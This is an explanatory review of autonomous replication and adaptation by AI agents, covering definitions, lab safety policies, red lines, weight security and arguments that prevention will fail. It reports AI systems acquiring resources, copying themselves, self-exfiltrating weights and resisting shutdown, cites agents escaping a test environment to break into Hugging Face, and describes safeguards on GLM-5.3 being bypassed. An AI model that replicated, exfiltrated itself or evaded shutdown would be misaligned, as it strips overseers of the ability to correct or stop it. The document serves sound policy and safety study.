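# Autonomous replication and adaptation by AI systems: the risk, the case for preventing it, and whether prevention can work

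## What autonomous replication and adaptation means

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is the ability of an AI system to acquire resources, make working copies of itself and adjust to new conditions without human control. Researchers who test AI systems for dangerous abilities coined the term in 2023, and it now appears in company safety policies and international reviews of AI risk. A developer can shut down a program that runs on the developer's own computers. The concern is that if a program pays for its own computers and installs itself on new ones faster than people find the old ones, no single person or company can shut it down. Some researchers want laboratories and governments to prevent ARA. Others expect prevention to fail and would rather study and steer replicating systems, and still others think replication is the wrong danger to watch.

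### Models, weights and agents

An AI *model* is a computer program that takes in data, often text, and produces an output, often more text. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written line by line. Training adjusts a very long list of numbers, the *parameters*, until the outputs improve, and the file that holds the finished numbers is the model's *weights*. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers release their models, explains that the weights capture what the model has learned. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes, and many current models are several times larger.

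Most leading developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release *open-weight models*, whose weights they publish. Anyone can then use and modify the model without restriction, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out, and the developer cannot recall it.

By itself, a model only answers requests. It becomes an *agent* when ordinary software connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. The software and text files around the model are the *scaffold*. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual contents as standing instructions that precede every request, code that passes the model's commands to its tools, and code that picks the answer out of the model's output.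 Scaffolds can be very small. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the model it released in March 2023, describes one that was little more than a loop through which the model could run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. A scaffold like that is small enough to email, but running the model's weights takes a rack of specialised chips.

### Resources, copies and adaptation

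*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment et al., 2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a cluster of abilities in language-model agents: acquiring resources, creating copies of themselves, and adapting to new challenges they meet in the outside world.

Resources are mostly money and computing power. For example, an agent could take a job on a freelancing site, build a booking page for a small theatre, and spend the fee on next month's server rent. If it earns more than its running costs, it can use the surplus to rent a second server, but if it earns less, it stops running when its money is gone.

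Copying an AI system is like setting up a new laptop to work like the old one. Someone or something has to install the programs, move the files and passwords across, and fix whatever fails to start. An AI system whose copies can also make copies is a *replicator*, and its numbers can grow very fast. If every system makes one copy in each round, one system becomes 1,024 after ten rounds. Running thousands of instances of a popular chatbot does not make it a replicator, because the company behind it starts the instances, pays for them and can stop them.

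Adaptation means dealing with problems that arise along the way. The freelancing site might redesign its login page, a bank might add an identity check, or a software update might break the installation. Any of these would stop a program that follows a fixed list of steps, but an adaptive agent works out what has changed and finds another way to finish the job.

"Autonomous" here means free of human control, but an autonomous system can still use a good deal of human labour. In tests that OpenAI describes, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to get help solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. A researcher relayed the messages. The worker supplied a skill that the model lacked but had no say in how the model used it. An agent with money could similarly hire people to set up its servers.

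In 2023, Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher on the team that produced that year's definition, sketched a threshold for how much of each ability is enough. He presented it as a rough attempt rather than an official standard. He imagined an agent already in an unmonitored data centre, with internet access, a modest sum of money, and a copy of its own weights and scaffold. The agent meets the threshold if it can fund and create replicas that have roughly the same starting resources as it had, and can plausibly withstand attempts to shut it down. It does not need to have escaped from its developer, since a thief or a curious enthusiast could have put it in the data centre.

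Since nobody can safely let an agent loose to see whether it takes over a slice of the economy, Wijk made four simplifying assumptions:

- The agent only has to go from one copy to a few, and the tester assumes that the process scales.
- Its resistance to shutdown only has to be plausible. Being hard to detect would do, and so would drawing on several independent sources of computing power.
- The world changes about as much as it might in a year. A website may close or a bank may tighten its checks a little, but the agent need not cope with an internet that demands biometric proof of humanity at every step.
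- Where a realistic test would be illegal or harmful, the tester assumes that circumstances favour the agent.

Each assumption makes the threshold easier to reach, so an error is more likely to be a false alarm than a missed danger. The first matters most, because a few copies can cover their costs with a few freelance jobs, while a million would compete with one another for work and attract many people trying to remove them.

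Wijk conceded that his threshold depends so much on the tester's judgement that two teams might reach different verdicts, and he proposed using concrete tasks to show roughly where it lies. Any agent above the threshold should manage the easy tasks, such as opening an email account or fixing a small bug in its own web browser, but completing them is little evidence that an agent is above it. Borderline tasks include building a full commercial website, for which a real client was offering about $2,000, and retraining a small open-weight model. Raising a million dollars for a start-up is well above the threshold. A developer could then promise that no agent running on its models would complete more than some fraction of the borderline tasks, perhaps half.

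Later definitions have different requirements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the company tracks dangerous abilities, counts a system only if it can also resist shutdown and commit illegal acts that add up to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It excludes any system that does this through abilities OpenAI tracks under other headings, such as cyberattack, so an agent that spread by breaking into computers would fall mainly under cybersecurity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by experts from more than 30 countries, requires only that a system be able to create or maintain "copies or variants" of itself in various circumstances. A model could meet the second definition years before it met the first, so a headline that an AI "can replicate"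 means little until the reader knows which definition the tester used.

### What a copy consists of

In the most literal form of copying, a model moves its own weights to another computer. When the developer keeps those weights private, this is called *self-exfiltration*, and the model has to get a very large, closely guarded file out of the company's systems. This would be the hardest kind of copying to achieve and among the hardest to undo, because the developer would no longer control the file needed to run the model.

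An agent that runs on an open-weight model does not have to transfer the model's weights to a new server, because the new copy can download them from a public website. The agent only has to transfer its scaffold and any notes it has accumulated. The GPT-4 test included a similar task, in which the model had to set up an open-source language model on a new server. Success would have produced a working AI system, but not another GPT-4. An agent that cannot access its own weights could still create a successor this way, by giving its instructions to a different, probably weaker, model.

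In the lightest form of replication, an agent copies only its scaffold and rents the model. Each copy is a small program on a server, with an account at a company that sells access to a model over the internet. The GPT-4 test as a whole took this form. According to OpenAI, the testers examined whether such a program, given a little money and an account with a model provider, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. GPT-4's weights would have stayed on OpenAI's servers throughout. This still counts as self-replication because the definition concerns agents, and an agent that starts a second working agent like itself has replicated, even if the model never moves. This kind of copying costs almost nothing, but every copy depends on a provider that can close its account, which greatly affects whether such copies could last.

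### How a copy can change

The simplest way for an agent to adapt is to leave notes for later copies of itself. For example, it can record that a certain site rejected its application and why, and the next copy reads the file before it starts. Neither the model nor the code changes. Researchers have used this idea for years in systems such as Reflexion, in which a model writes a criticism of its failed attempt and reads it before trying again.

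An agent can also rewrite its scaffold, meaning its standing instructions or the code that runs its tools. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, a population of agents proposes changes to its own code and the versions that score best are kept, while the underlying model stays the same.

Retraining the weights is the deepest form of adaptation and requires the most. An agent needs the weights themselves, suitable chips, and examples or a score to learn from. If it rents its model, it can retrain it only if the provider sells retraining as a service.

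Hebbar and colleagues measured how much an AI agent improves when its scaffold is rewritten and when its model is retrained. They built a system in which one agent improves another by rewriting its scaffold, retraining its model, or alternating between the two. The test was to choose the correct criminal charge, out of 191 in Chinese law, from a description of the case. Rewriting the scaffold raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, where it levelled off. Much of that gain came from new code that sorted the cases by an older statistical method. Retraining the model then raised accuracy to 70.1%. Scaffold changes, which even an agent with a rented model can make, therefore improved this system a great deal before they stopped helping. However, the system had an automatic grader that reported the exact score after every attempt. An agent supporting itself on the internet would have only indirect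 signs of how well it was doing, such as its bank balance and whether its copies were still responding.

### Worms and self-improving AI

Programs that copy themselves are much older than language models. OpenAI traces its use of "autonomously replicate" to the Morris worm of 1988. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. An ordinary worm spreads only by the routes its author wrote into it, so it stops once the owners of the computers close those routes. An ARA system could look for a new route, or rent computers instead of breaking into them. But a capable AI model needs expensive hardware or an account with a provider, while a worm can run unnoticed on almost any machine it reaches. The two categories can overlap, since a worm could carry a model, or call one over the internet, to choose its next step.

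ARA is also distinct from self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In 2025 OpenAI divided what it had previously called "model autonomy" into self-improvement, ARA, and long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without direction. A model could design its own successor inside a laboratory, with staff approving each step, and never copy itself, while a replicator could spread for years without becoming more capable. Hebbar and colleagues' system, for example, improves agents but does not spread. Self-improvement and ARA overlap when a replicator begins to retrain its own weights.

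### Ability, tendency and opportunity

Researchers distinguish an AI system's *capability*, what it can do when asked, from its *propensity*, what it tends to do unasked. Kinniment and colleagues' definition of ARA concerns only capability. So did the GPT-4 test, in which the testers told the model that its goal was to gain power and become hard to shut down. If GPT-4 had succeeded, the test would not have shown whether it would ever try to replicate without being told to. Nor does a model's refusal to copy itself show that it is unable to.

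Bengio and colleagues add a third condition, the *deployment environment*, which covers the setting where people use the system, what it can access and what it is permitted to do. For example, an agent that manages a company's cloud computing rents servers every day, which a customer-service chatbot has no means of doing. According to them, humans lose control of an AI system only when capability, propensity and opportunity are all present. They also define the relevant abilities only by a system's observable outputs and effects, so the definitions don't depend on whether the system is conscious or wants anything.

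A model's propensity to replicate matters less when someone is willing to instruct it to, because that person needs only a model that can. OpenAI's definition covers replication "when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative".

Researchers measure ARA for two reasons. A population of self-sustaining AI systems might be dangerous in itself, and replication draws on so many skills at once (planning, programming, earning money, recovering from mistakes) that it serves as a measure of general autonomy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, uses a similar ability in the second way. It lists the ability to "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures" as one sign of the highest level of autonomy, along with outperforming leading experts on long projects. A measure of autonomy only has to track general ability,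 and some researchers doubt that this one does so well. Judging the danger also requires knowing whether the copies could earn enough to keep running and survive people's attempts to delete them.

### Where the term came from

Calls to restrain self-replicating AI came before any system could attempt to replicate itself. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on risks from powerful technologies, published the *Asilomar AI Principles*, a list of 23 principles from a conference it held for researchers in Asilomar, California. Under Principle 22, systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their "quality or quantity" must be subject to strict safety and control measures. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed the principles. Principle 22 does not separate self-improvement from replication, and it provides no way to tell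 when a system has become capable of either.

A first attempt to test for this ability came before the release of GPT-4, when OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the independent organisation METR. Beth Barnes, who led that team, described the ability as gaining resources autonomously and evading human oversight. The team found GPT-4 ineffective at it, and went on to write the 2023 report, with Kinniment as first author, that gave the ability its present name. The GPT-4 test had covered making money, making copies and the program's robustness. The report replaced robustness with adaptation to new challenges, which an agent can show without trying to hide or resist removal. Wijk's threshold restored resistance to shutdown, and OpenAI's 2025 definition includes it explicitly.

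## The case for preventing replication, and what labs and governments have done

People who want to prevent ARA mainly fear that humans could no longer shut the AI down. In 2023 and 2024, three leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) were worried enough about this to include replication in their safety policies. All three have since given it lower priority or removed it, while many scientists have continued to call for a ban.

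### The argument from loss of shutdown

The preventers' argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Shutdown is the last safeguard. Training, testing and monitoring may all fail to keep a system from doing harm, and people can then still turn it off.
2. To turn a system off, people must know which computers it runs on and have some power over them. Copies in unknown places remove both conditions.
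3. The loss may be permanent, because any copy that people miss can make more.
4. If people cannot restore a safeguard once they have lost it, they have to protect it in advance.
5. Therefore developers and governments should stop autonomous replication before it happens, by keeping AI systems from gaining the ability or by keeping capable systems from using it.

OpenAI made much the same argument in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The company wrote that if a model managed to replicate and survive, controlling it "would be very difficult", and the model might adapt to attempts to shut it down.

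The first premise needs a qualification for open-weight models. Their developers can no longer recall them, but most copies run on computers whose owners know about them and can stop them. Replication would remove that control as well.

The third premise depends on rates. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, the number doubles every week, and a single clean-up deletes 99% of them. Ten remain, and seven weeks later there are more than 1,000 again. But removing more than half of the copies every week would eventually eliminate them, even if people never found them all at once. So the loss is permanent only if copies multiply faster than people can remove them, or if some can hide indefinitely and resume copying later.

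Preventing replication could mean banning either the ability or the behaviour. Replication draws on skills that customers pay for in agents, so a ban on the ability would rule out many useful agents. A ban on the behaviour would allow them, but it depends on training, monitoring and access limits working continuously at every company that runs a model able to replicate.

Supporters of prevention must also assume, often without saying so, that it can succeed with trade-offs people will accept. Those who would rather study and steer replicating systems mostly reject this assumption.

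### A proposed non-proliferation treaty

In 2024 a safety researcher in Paris argued that the field was neglecting ARA and should make an international non-proliferation treaty one of its first demands. If a suitable chip costs a dollar an hour to rent, an agent that can reliably earn a dollar an hour can begin to multiply. The researcher expected the number of copies to level off at some point, but the population could still persist like an endemic virus, at a stable level that nobody can bring down to zero.

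Eradication would be hard because the original model would already be circulating on file-sharing networks. Restarting every large cloud provider would not be enough, since a copy could wait on a private computer or an enthusiast could launch a new one. Shutting down the internet would cut off the supply chains that feed cities. The researcher put the chance of a gradual, irreversible loss of control at 60% once systems could both hide and resist shutdown, but this was a personal estimate with no calculation behind it. The researcher thought the earliest replicators would probably be clumsy enough to stop, and did not expect them to kill people straight away. The main uncertainty was whether they would cause enough trouble to warn people before more capable ones arrived.

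A treaty of this kind would mostly affect open-weight models. Once a model is released, anyone in the world can copy it, so the treaty would have to bind every developer before they published anything. The proposal does not specify which models it would cover, who would inspect them or what would happen to a country that broke the rules. Nuclear inspectors can count fuel rods and centrifuges, but model weights can be copied without anything going missing. Inspectors would probably do better to watch the large data centres where developers train the models, because data centres are much harder to hide than weights.

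### Reasons of a company's own

Legal liability gives even a company that doubts most of this a reason to keep its models from copying themselves. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts. That November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. The suit concerns a break-in rather than replication, but a company whose model was spreading across strangers' computers could expect a similar suit, and the harm might continue while the court heard the case.

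Another reason is that the weights are valuable. Anthropic (2023) promised to treat them as core intellectual property in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out which abilities require which safeguards. Many of the same security measures help against both theft by outsiders and escape by the model, and the policy grouped the two as "containment risks", meaning dangers that come from merely possessing a powerful model.

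Replication tests can also provide early warning because they measure general autonomy, which OpenAI described in 2023 as a prerequisite for self-exfiltration, self-improvement and acquiring resources. A company that sees scores rise therefore has reason to examine the model more closely, even if no replicator could last a week on the open internet.

### Anthropic: from threshold to checkpoint to nothing

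Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous microbes. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2 and named two kinds of ability that would move a model to ASL-3. One was any ability that would substantially raise the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, for instance with biological weapons. The other was "autonomous replication in the lab", which meant early signs that a model could replicate on its own in tests where nobody tried to stop it.

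A model met this second threshold if it succeeded on half of a set of tasks. Participants in the online discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* concluded that these tasks were simpler precursors to replication, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. When Anthropic later ran the tests, it used five tasks and gave the model ten attempts at each, counting a task as passed if at least one attempt succeeded. A model could therefore meet the threshold by succeeding once on each of three tasks.

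Anthropic promised to pause training if a model crossed the threshold, unless the company had already secured the weights well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them. It would test for warning signs every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. If a model was found to have passed the threshold during training, staff would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior managers would consider deleting them.

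But Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model was unlikely to get past even simple security or to survive long in the real world. The security measures were mainly there because a thief might misuse the model, and because there was a small chance that later improvements would enable a stolen copy to survive and spread. Full replication appeared only in a tentative description of ASL-4, a level at which a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it.

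In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from that May, kept the checkpoint and explained the change. The company had first chosen replication to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and it now believed that the abilities "at the levels we initially considered" did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. The tasks were about as hard as before, again taking an expert two to eight hours, but a model that passed them would trigger milder consequences. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so, publish an update, and start testing for a new threshold, the ability to automate AI research.

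A critic from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, objected that Anthropic had replaced a number with a description and was in effect asking the public to trust it. Others in the same discussion replied that the number had never been very firm, since the 2023 policy described its listed tasks as placeholders. Both points seem right, because the 50% rule was vague about which tasks counted but did at least commit Anthropic to act on a score. The discussion also brought out a smaller change, which was that the old policy used the term "containment", which included a model's own escape, while the new one referred only to "security" against people who might steal the weights.

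Secondary accounts report that Anthropic dropped replication entirely in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, and the policy's list of thresholds confirms this. The list has four entries: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. It includes neither replication nor the checkpoint. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026), in force since July, has the same four entries with some new wording.

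When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it gave general reasons and did not mention replication. It said that models had approached the old thresholds without clearly passing or failing them, so the thresholds had done little to persuade anyone else to act, and that governments had moved slowly. The highest safety levels also required protection that no company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if one careful company paused while its rivals carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

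GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds a further justification for the new policy. Under the old one, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy at Anthropic and had helped to devise such policies in 2023, defended the rewrite on similar grounds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that a rigid promise is useful only if its author has predicted the future well, and that otherwise it ties safety staff to the wrong tasks.

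These reasons support loosening every commitment in the policy, so they do not explain why replication came off the list while sabotage and automated research stayed on it. The explanation from 2024 does not help much either. If the first threshold was too low, Anthropic could have set a higher one, along the lines of its ASL-4 sketch, but no later list of thresholds contains one. The sabotage entry may cover part of the gap. It concerns systems with extensive access to sensitive assets, mostly inside AI companies, that could irreversibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe. A model that copied itself out of Anthropic's data centres might qualify, but a rented model that a customer had set up to earn money and copy itself probably would not.

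### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI started with a stricter rule than Anthropic's. Its 2023 framework graded "model autonomy" from low to critical. Renting a server or completing a small freelance job was a sign of medium risk. A model reached the critical level if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction, copy its own weights out despite prevailing security, or do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that remained at the critical level even with safeguards.

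OpenAI split up autonomy in its 2025 framework and made only self-improvement a Tracked Category, for which it sets thresholds and prepares safeguards. A danger must meet five criteria to qualify: there is a plausible path to severe harm, the ability can be measured, the harm would be large enough in scale, people could not have caused it with the tools of 2021, and it would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI made ARA a Research Category instead because it considered the threat models for ARA "not yet sufficiently mature".

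OpenAI classes autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as a Research Category and self-improvement as a Tracked Category, which makes a large practical difference. If a model reaches the critical level in self-improvement, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. For replication, the only response the framework lists is to make ARA a Tracked Category. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to work on threat models and better tests for its Research Categories, but the framework names no level of replication ability at which the company would stop development.

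Fortune (2025) reported that some people praised the new framework for its stronger emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication, which would have stopped development under the old version. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models that someone has trained further for a particular purpose. This matters for replication because further training can remove a model's refusals.

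In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the reasoning itself, arguing that a company that defends only against moves it can lay out in detail will fail, above all with autonomous replication. OpenAI could fairly reply that nobody can build or test a safeguard without some idea of what it is for. But the objection is strong where the harm might be permanent. ARA arguably passes OpenAI's fifth test more easily than its second, so the company may be waiting for better measurements of the kind of danger for which delay is most risky.

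Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed a similar course. The first version, in May 2024, had an autonomy threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. The second, in February 2025, dropped this threshold, kept those for cyberattack and automated AI research, and added an approach to models that might deceive their overseers. The third, in September 2025, had more on models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. That covers the loss of control feared by people who want to prevent replication, but it doesn't single out copying as a cause.

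### Red lines and laws

Scientists' statements have been blunter than the companies' policies. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on a short list of red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so an agent could not avoid the rule by setting up a different model as its successor. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent figures and organisations supported in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 and gave autonomous self-replication as one example of what they might prohibit.

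The Beijing wording goes further than the Asilomar principle of 2017, which asked only for strict control of self-replicating systems. It also shifts the focus to what a system is *able* to do, so a model that could copy itself but never tried would still break the rule. This rule is easier to test than a ban on behaviour, because evaluators can measure an ability in a laboratory. But it is far more expensive to obey, because companies are trying to sell the skills that replication requires.

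Laws have so far treated replication as a risk for developers to manage. A recital to the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists models "making copies of themselves" among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose AI. Recitals explain a law and create no duties by themselves, but the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice to help companies comply. It lists loss of control as one of four risks that companies must always consider, and self-replication as one possible source of it. A company whose model can replicate can therefore still satisfy the rules if it has examined the danger and can justify the remaining risk.

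China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, describes a future in which AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to seize control from humans. The document is guidance and sets no replication test for developers to pass. In the United States, California and New York have started to require developers to publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic credits companies' voluntary policies with helping to shape such laws. But a requirement to publish a framework does not oblige a company to include replication in it, and the leading companies had begun taking it out.

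The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It has not become law. According to the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The pause would hold back new AI systems that can replicate, at least in the United States, but it would not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

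### What developers can do to their own models

Weight security is the measure most directly relevant to self-exfiltration. Anthropic has published a general description of its plans, under which more than one person must authorise access to the weights, access is temporary, and fake weights serve as bait to reveal intruders. The company also limits how fast data can leave its systems. Because a leading model's weights are so large, copying them under such a limit takes long enough that staff have time to notice. At one megabyte per second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to copy.

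There is little published evidence on how well efforts to secure model weights work, and most of it concerns human thieves. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy made the company invest more in security, but is unsure that the weights were the best focus. He worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would help against many threats. He also saw no plausible way to keep out state-backed attackers within about two years, short of pausing development or accepting restrictions nearly as severe.

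A model trying to copy itself out would be a different kind of adversary, since it already runs on the company's computers and may be helping to write the company's code. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the people its ASL-3 security must withstand, reasoning that the relevant dangers did not depend much on employees stealing weights. But a capable model working inside the company is more like an insider than an outside attacker, so the standard largely omits the case that matters most for self-exfiltration. Monitoring may fill some of the gap. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for logs of internal use at ASL-3, and for staff to watch them for unexpected attempts by AI systems to act in the real world.

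Companies can also train a model to refuse. This changes the model's behaviour both for agents that rent it and for agents inside the lab, but anyone who holds the weights can undo it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that further training could "almost certainly" remove such safeguards for less than 1% of the original training cost, so it decided to judge models by their underlying abilities, regardless of whether they refused. It also doubted that an ASL-3 model could pass its safety tests if the developer released the weights. While the weights stay private, developers can add filters that block dangerous requests, and Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's have become much harder to get around. But those filters target chemical and biological weapons, so their success is only indirect evidence about replication.

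Developers can no longer control an open-weight model once they release its weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a paid service but said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, because its hacking ability had jumped. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on well-defended software, up from 24.4% for its predecessor. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the jump to training that rewarded the model for finding and exploiting flaws, and says Z.ai had not intended so large an increase.

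A two-week delay gives defenders time to repair some of the flaws that such a model can find, but it does not change the model. The delay would do more if the tests could lead to a decision not to publish, but Z.ai announced the schedule in advance. The size of the danger being delayed is also open to dispute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the leading edge would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A month earlier, American and British government testers had tested Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model at the time, on 41 ExploitBench tasks. It never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, whereas the most capable private models, with safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average.

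Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit what the model could do. *The Next Web* reported that this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the skill evidently came from elsewhere, most likely from general training in programming, which no company wants to remove. The loss would also matter less to a replicator that rents its computers than to one that breaks into them. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, so anyone with enough computing power can now train the model on the material Moonshot removed.

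## The case that prevention will fail and replication should be studied and steered

Moonshot's filtering changed one model from one company. People who expect prevention to fail think every developer's safeguards are limited in the same way, because they cover only that developer's models and last only as long as the developer maintains them. A ban on replication would have to hold everywhere and indefinitely. These sceptics expect replicating agents to appear whatever the leading laboratories do, so they would rather study how such agents behave and influence which kinds spread.

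### Why prevention might fail

Suppose 20 developers can each build a model able to replicate, and each has a 99% chance of preventing it from doing so in any given year. The chance that all 20 succeed is about 82% for one year and about 13% for ten years in a row. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the developers fail independently, whereas a treaty or a common security standard could make all of them more reliable at once. But even if each were 99.9% reliable, the chance of at least one failure within ten years would be 18%. The number of capable developers will probably grow as training gets cheaper.

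Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) develop the argument at length in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. The agent they describe earns the money to keep itself running, copies itself between hosting companies and adapts without continuing human involvement, which is very close to ARA. They think no complete example exists yet but one could appear soon. Agents still struggle to earn money reliably, but an agent would only need to be profitable in one narrow line of work, or some of the time.

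Qu and colleagues doubt that cloud companies or governments could prevent such agents entirely. An agent could spread its copies across several companies and countries and keep its money in a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone with the right digital key can use without a bank account. Central control therefore "affects prevalence, not existence". They also don't expect the threat of lawsuits to deter people who act anonymously or for ideological reasons.

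Open-weight models are the clearest gap in prevention, because their developers cannot recall them. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and resell it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But in an outside test by the non-profit SaferAI, the previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

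Neither test asked a model to replicate. But renting a server and installing software on it looks far more innocent than attacking a network, so a model that agrees to the attack would probably also agree to copy itself. New laws seem unlikely to close the gap soon. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

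### Who would want a replicating agent

Criminals have released self-spreading programs they could not control. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage, respectively. WannaCry stopped after seven hours only because its code happened to contain a way to switch it off.

Other people are curious. Robert Morris, who released the 1988 worm, wanted to measure the size of the internet. In 2022 a group of artificial-life researchers built a self-replicating program on a test version of Ethereum. Ethereum is a *blockchain*, a shared record that thousands of computers keep and no single company controls. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes their aim as creating an artificial agent that lives for itself, "not as a tool for humans".

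Profit may be the most common motive. On Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024, each AI agent issues a digital token that people can buy. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes how an agent produces two "child" agents once its token reaches a set market value, with the token's holders voting on the children's traits. These agents depend heavily on people, who supply the money and help choose the offspring. Qu and colleagues add that most such projects have only one source of income, usually the tokens, so a change in one platform's rules could ruin them.

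That fragility gives developers a commercial reason to make their agents more independent, because an agent that can change platforms is a safer investment. Qu and colleagues expect the first commercial replicators to use arrangements that pay the developer. In one, all the copies share one wallet, so the developer can hold them back by withdrawing the money. In another, each copy keeps what it needs to run and sends the developer part of its surplus, so the developer profits but cannot cut off the copies' funds.

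### Replication that people run for profit

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, proposed a non-proliferation treaty. One reader replied that human-run replication would come first. The reader imagined a company that sells AI services at a profit, rents more computing power as demand grows, and lets its agents learn from their work in whatever way raises profits. Setting up servers is tedious, so the agents take over that job too. They now replicate and adapt, though the company can still shut down any that malfunction.

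The reader saw no step in this sequence where a red line would stop anyone, because companies already took each step separately. The Beijing red line, for example, would not apply, because the company approves the copies and pays for them.

The reader also argued that such companies would leave little room for ARA. They would compete until the price of AI services fell to roughly the cost of computing power, so an agent working for itself could earn no surplus to spend on copies. This is persuasive for honest work. An independent agent would probably have higher costs than a company, since it could not negotiate bulk prices and might lose its accounts whenever a provider noticed it. But this competition does not affect an agent that makes money from fraud or runs on stolen computers, so the surviving autonomous replicators might be mostly criminal.

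A human-run replicator could also become autonomous without anyone intending it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) imagines agents whose owners die, lose their digital keys or belong to an online collective whose members drift away. If such an agent holds its own money and runs on a blockchain, it can keep trading, hiring and replicating. Hu and Fangting call it "feral". An agent on ordinary rented servers would usually stop soon after its owner's credit card expired. The paper is speculative design, so it shows how an agent might become feral but not how often that would happen.

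### How much time restraint buys

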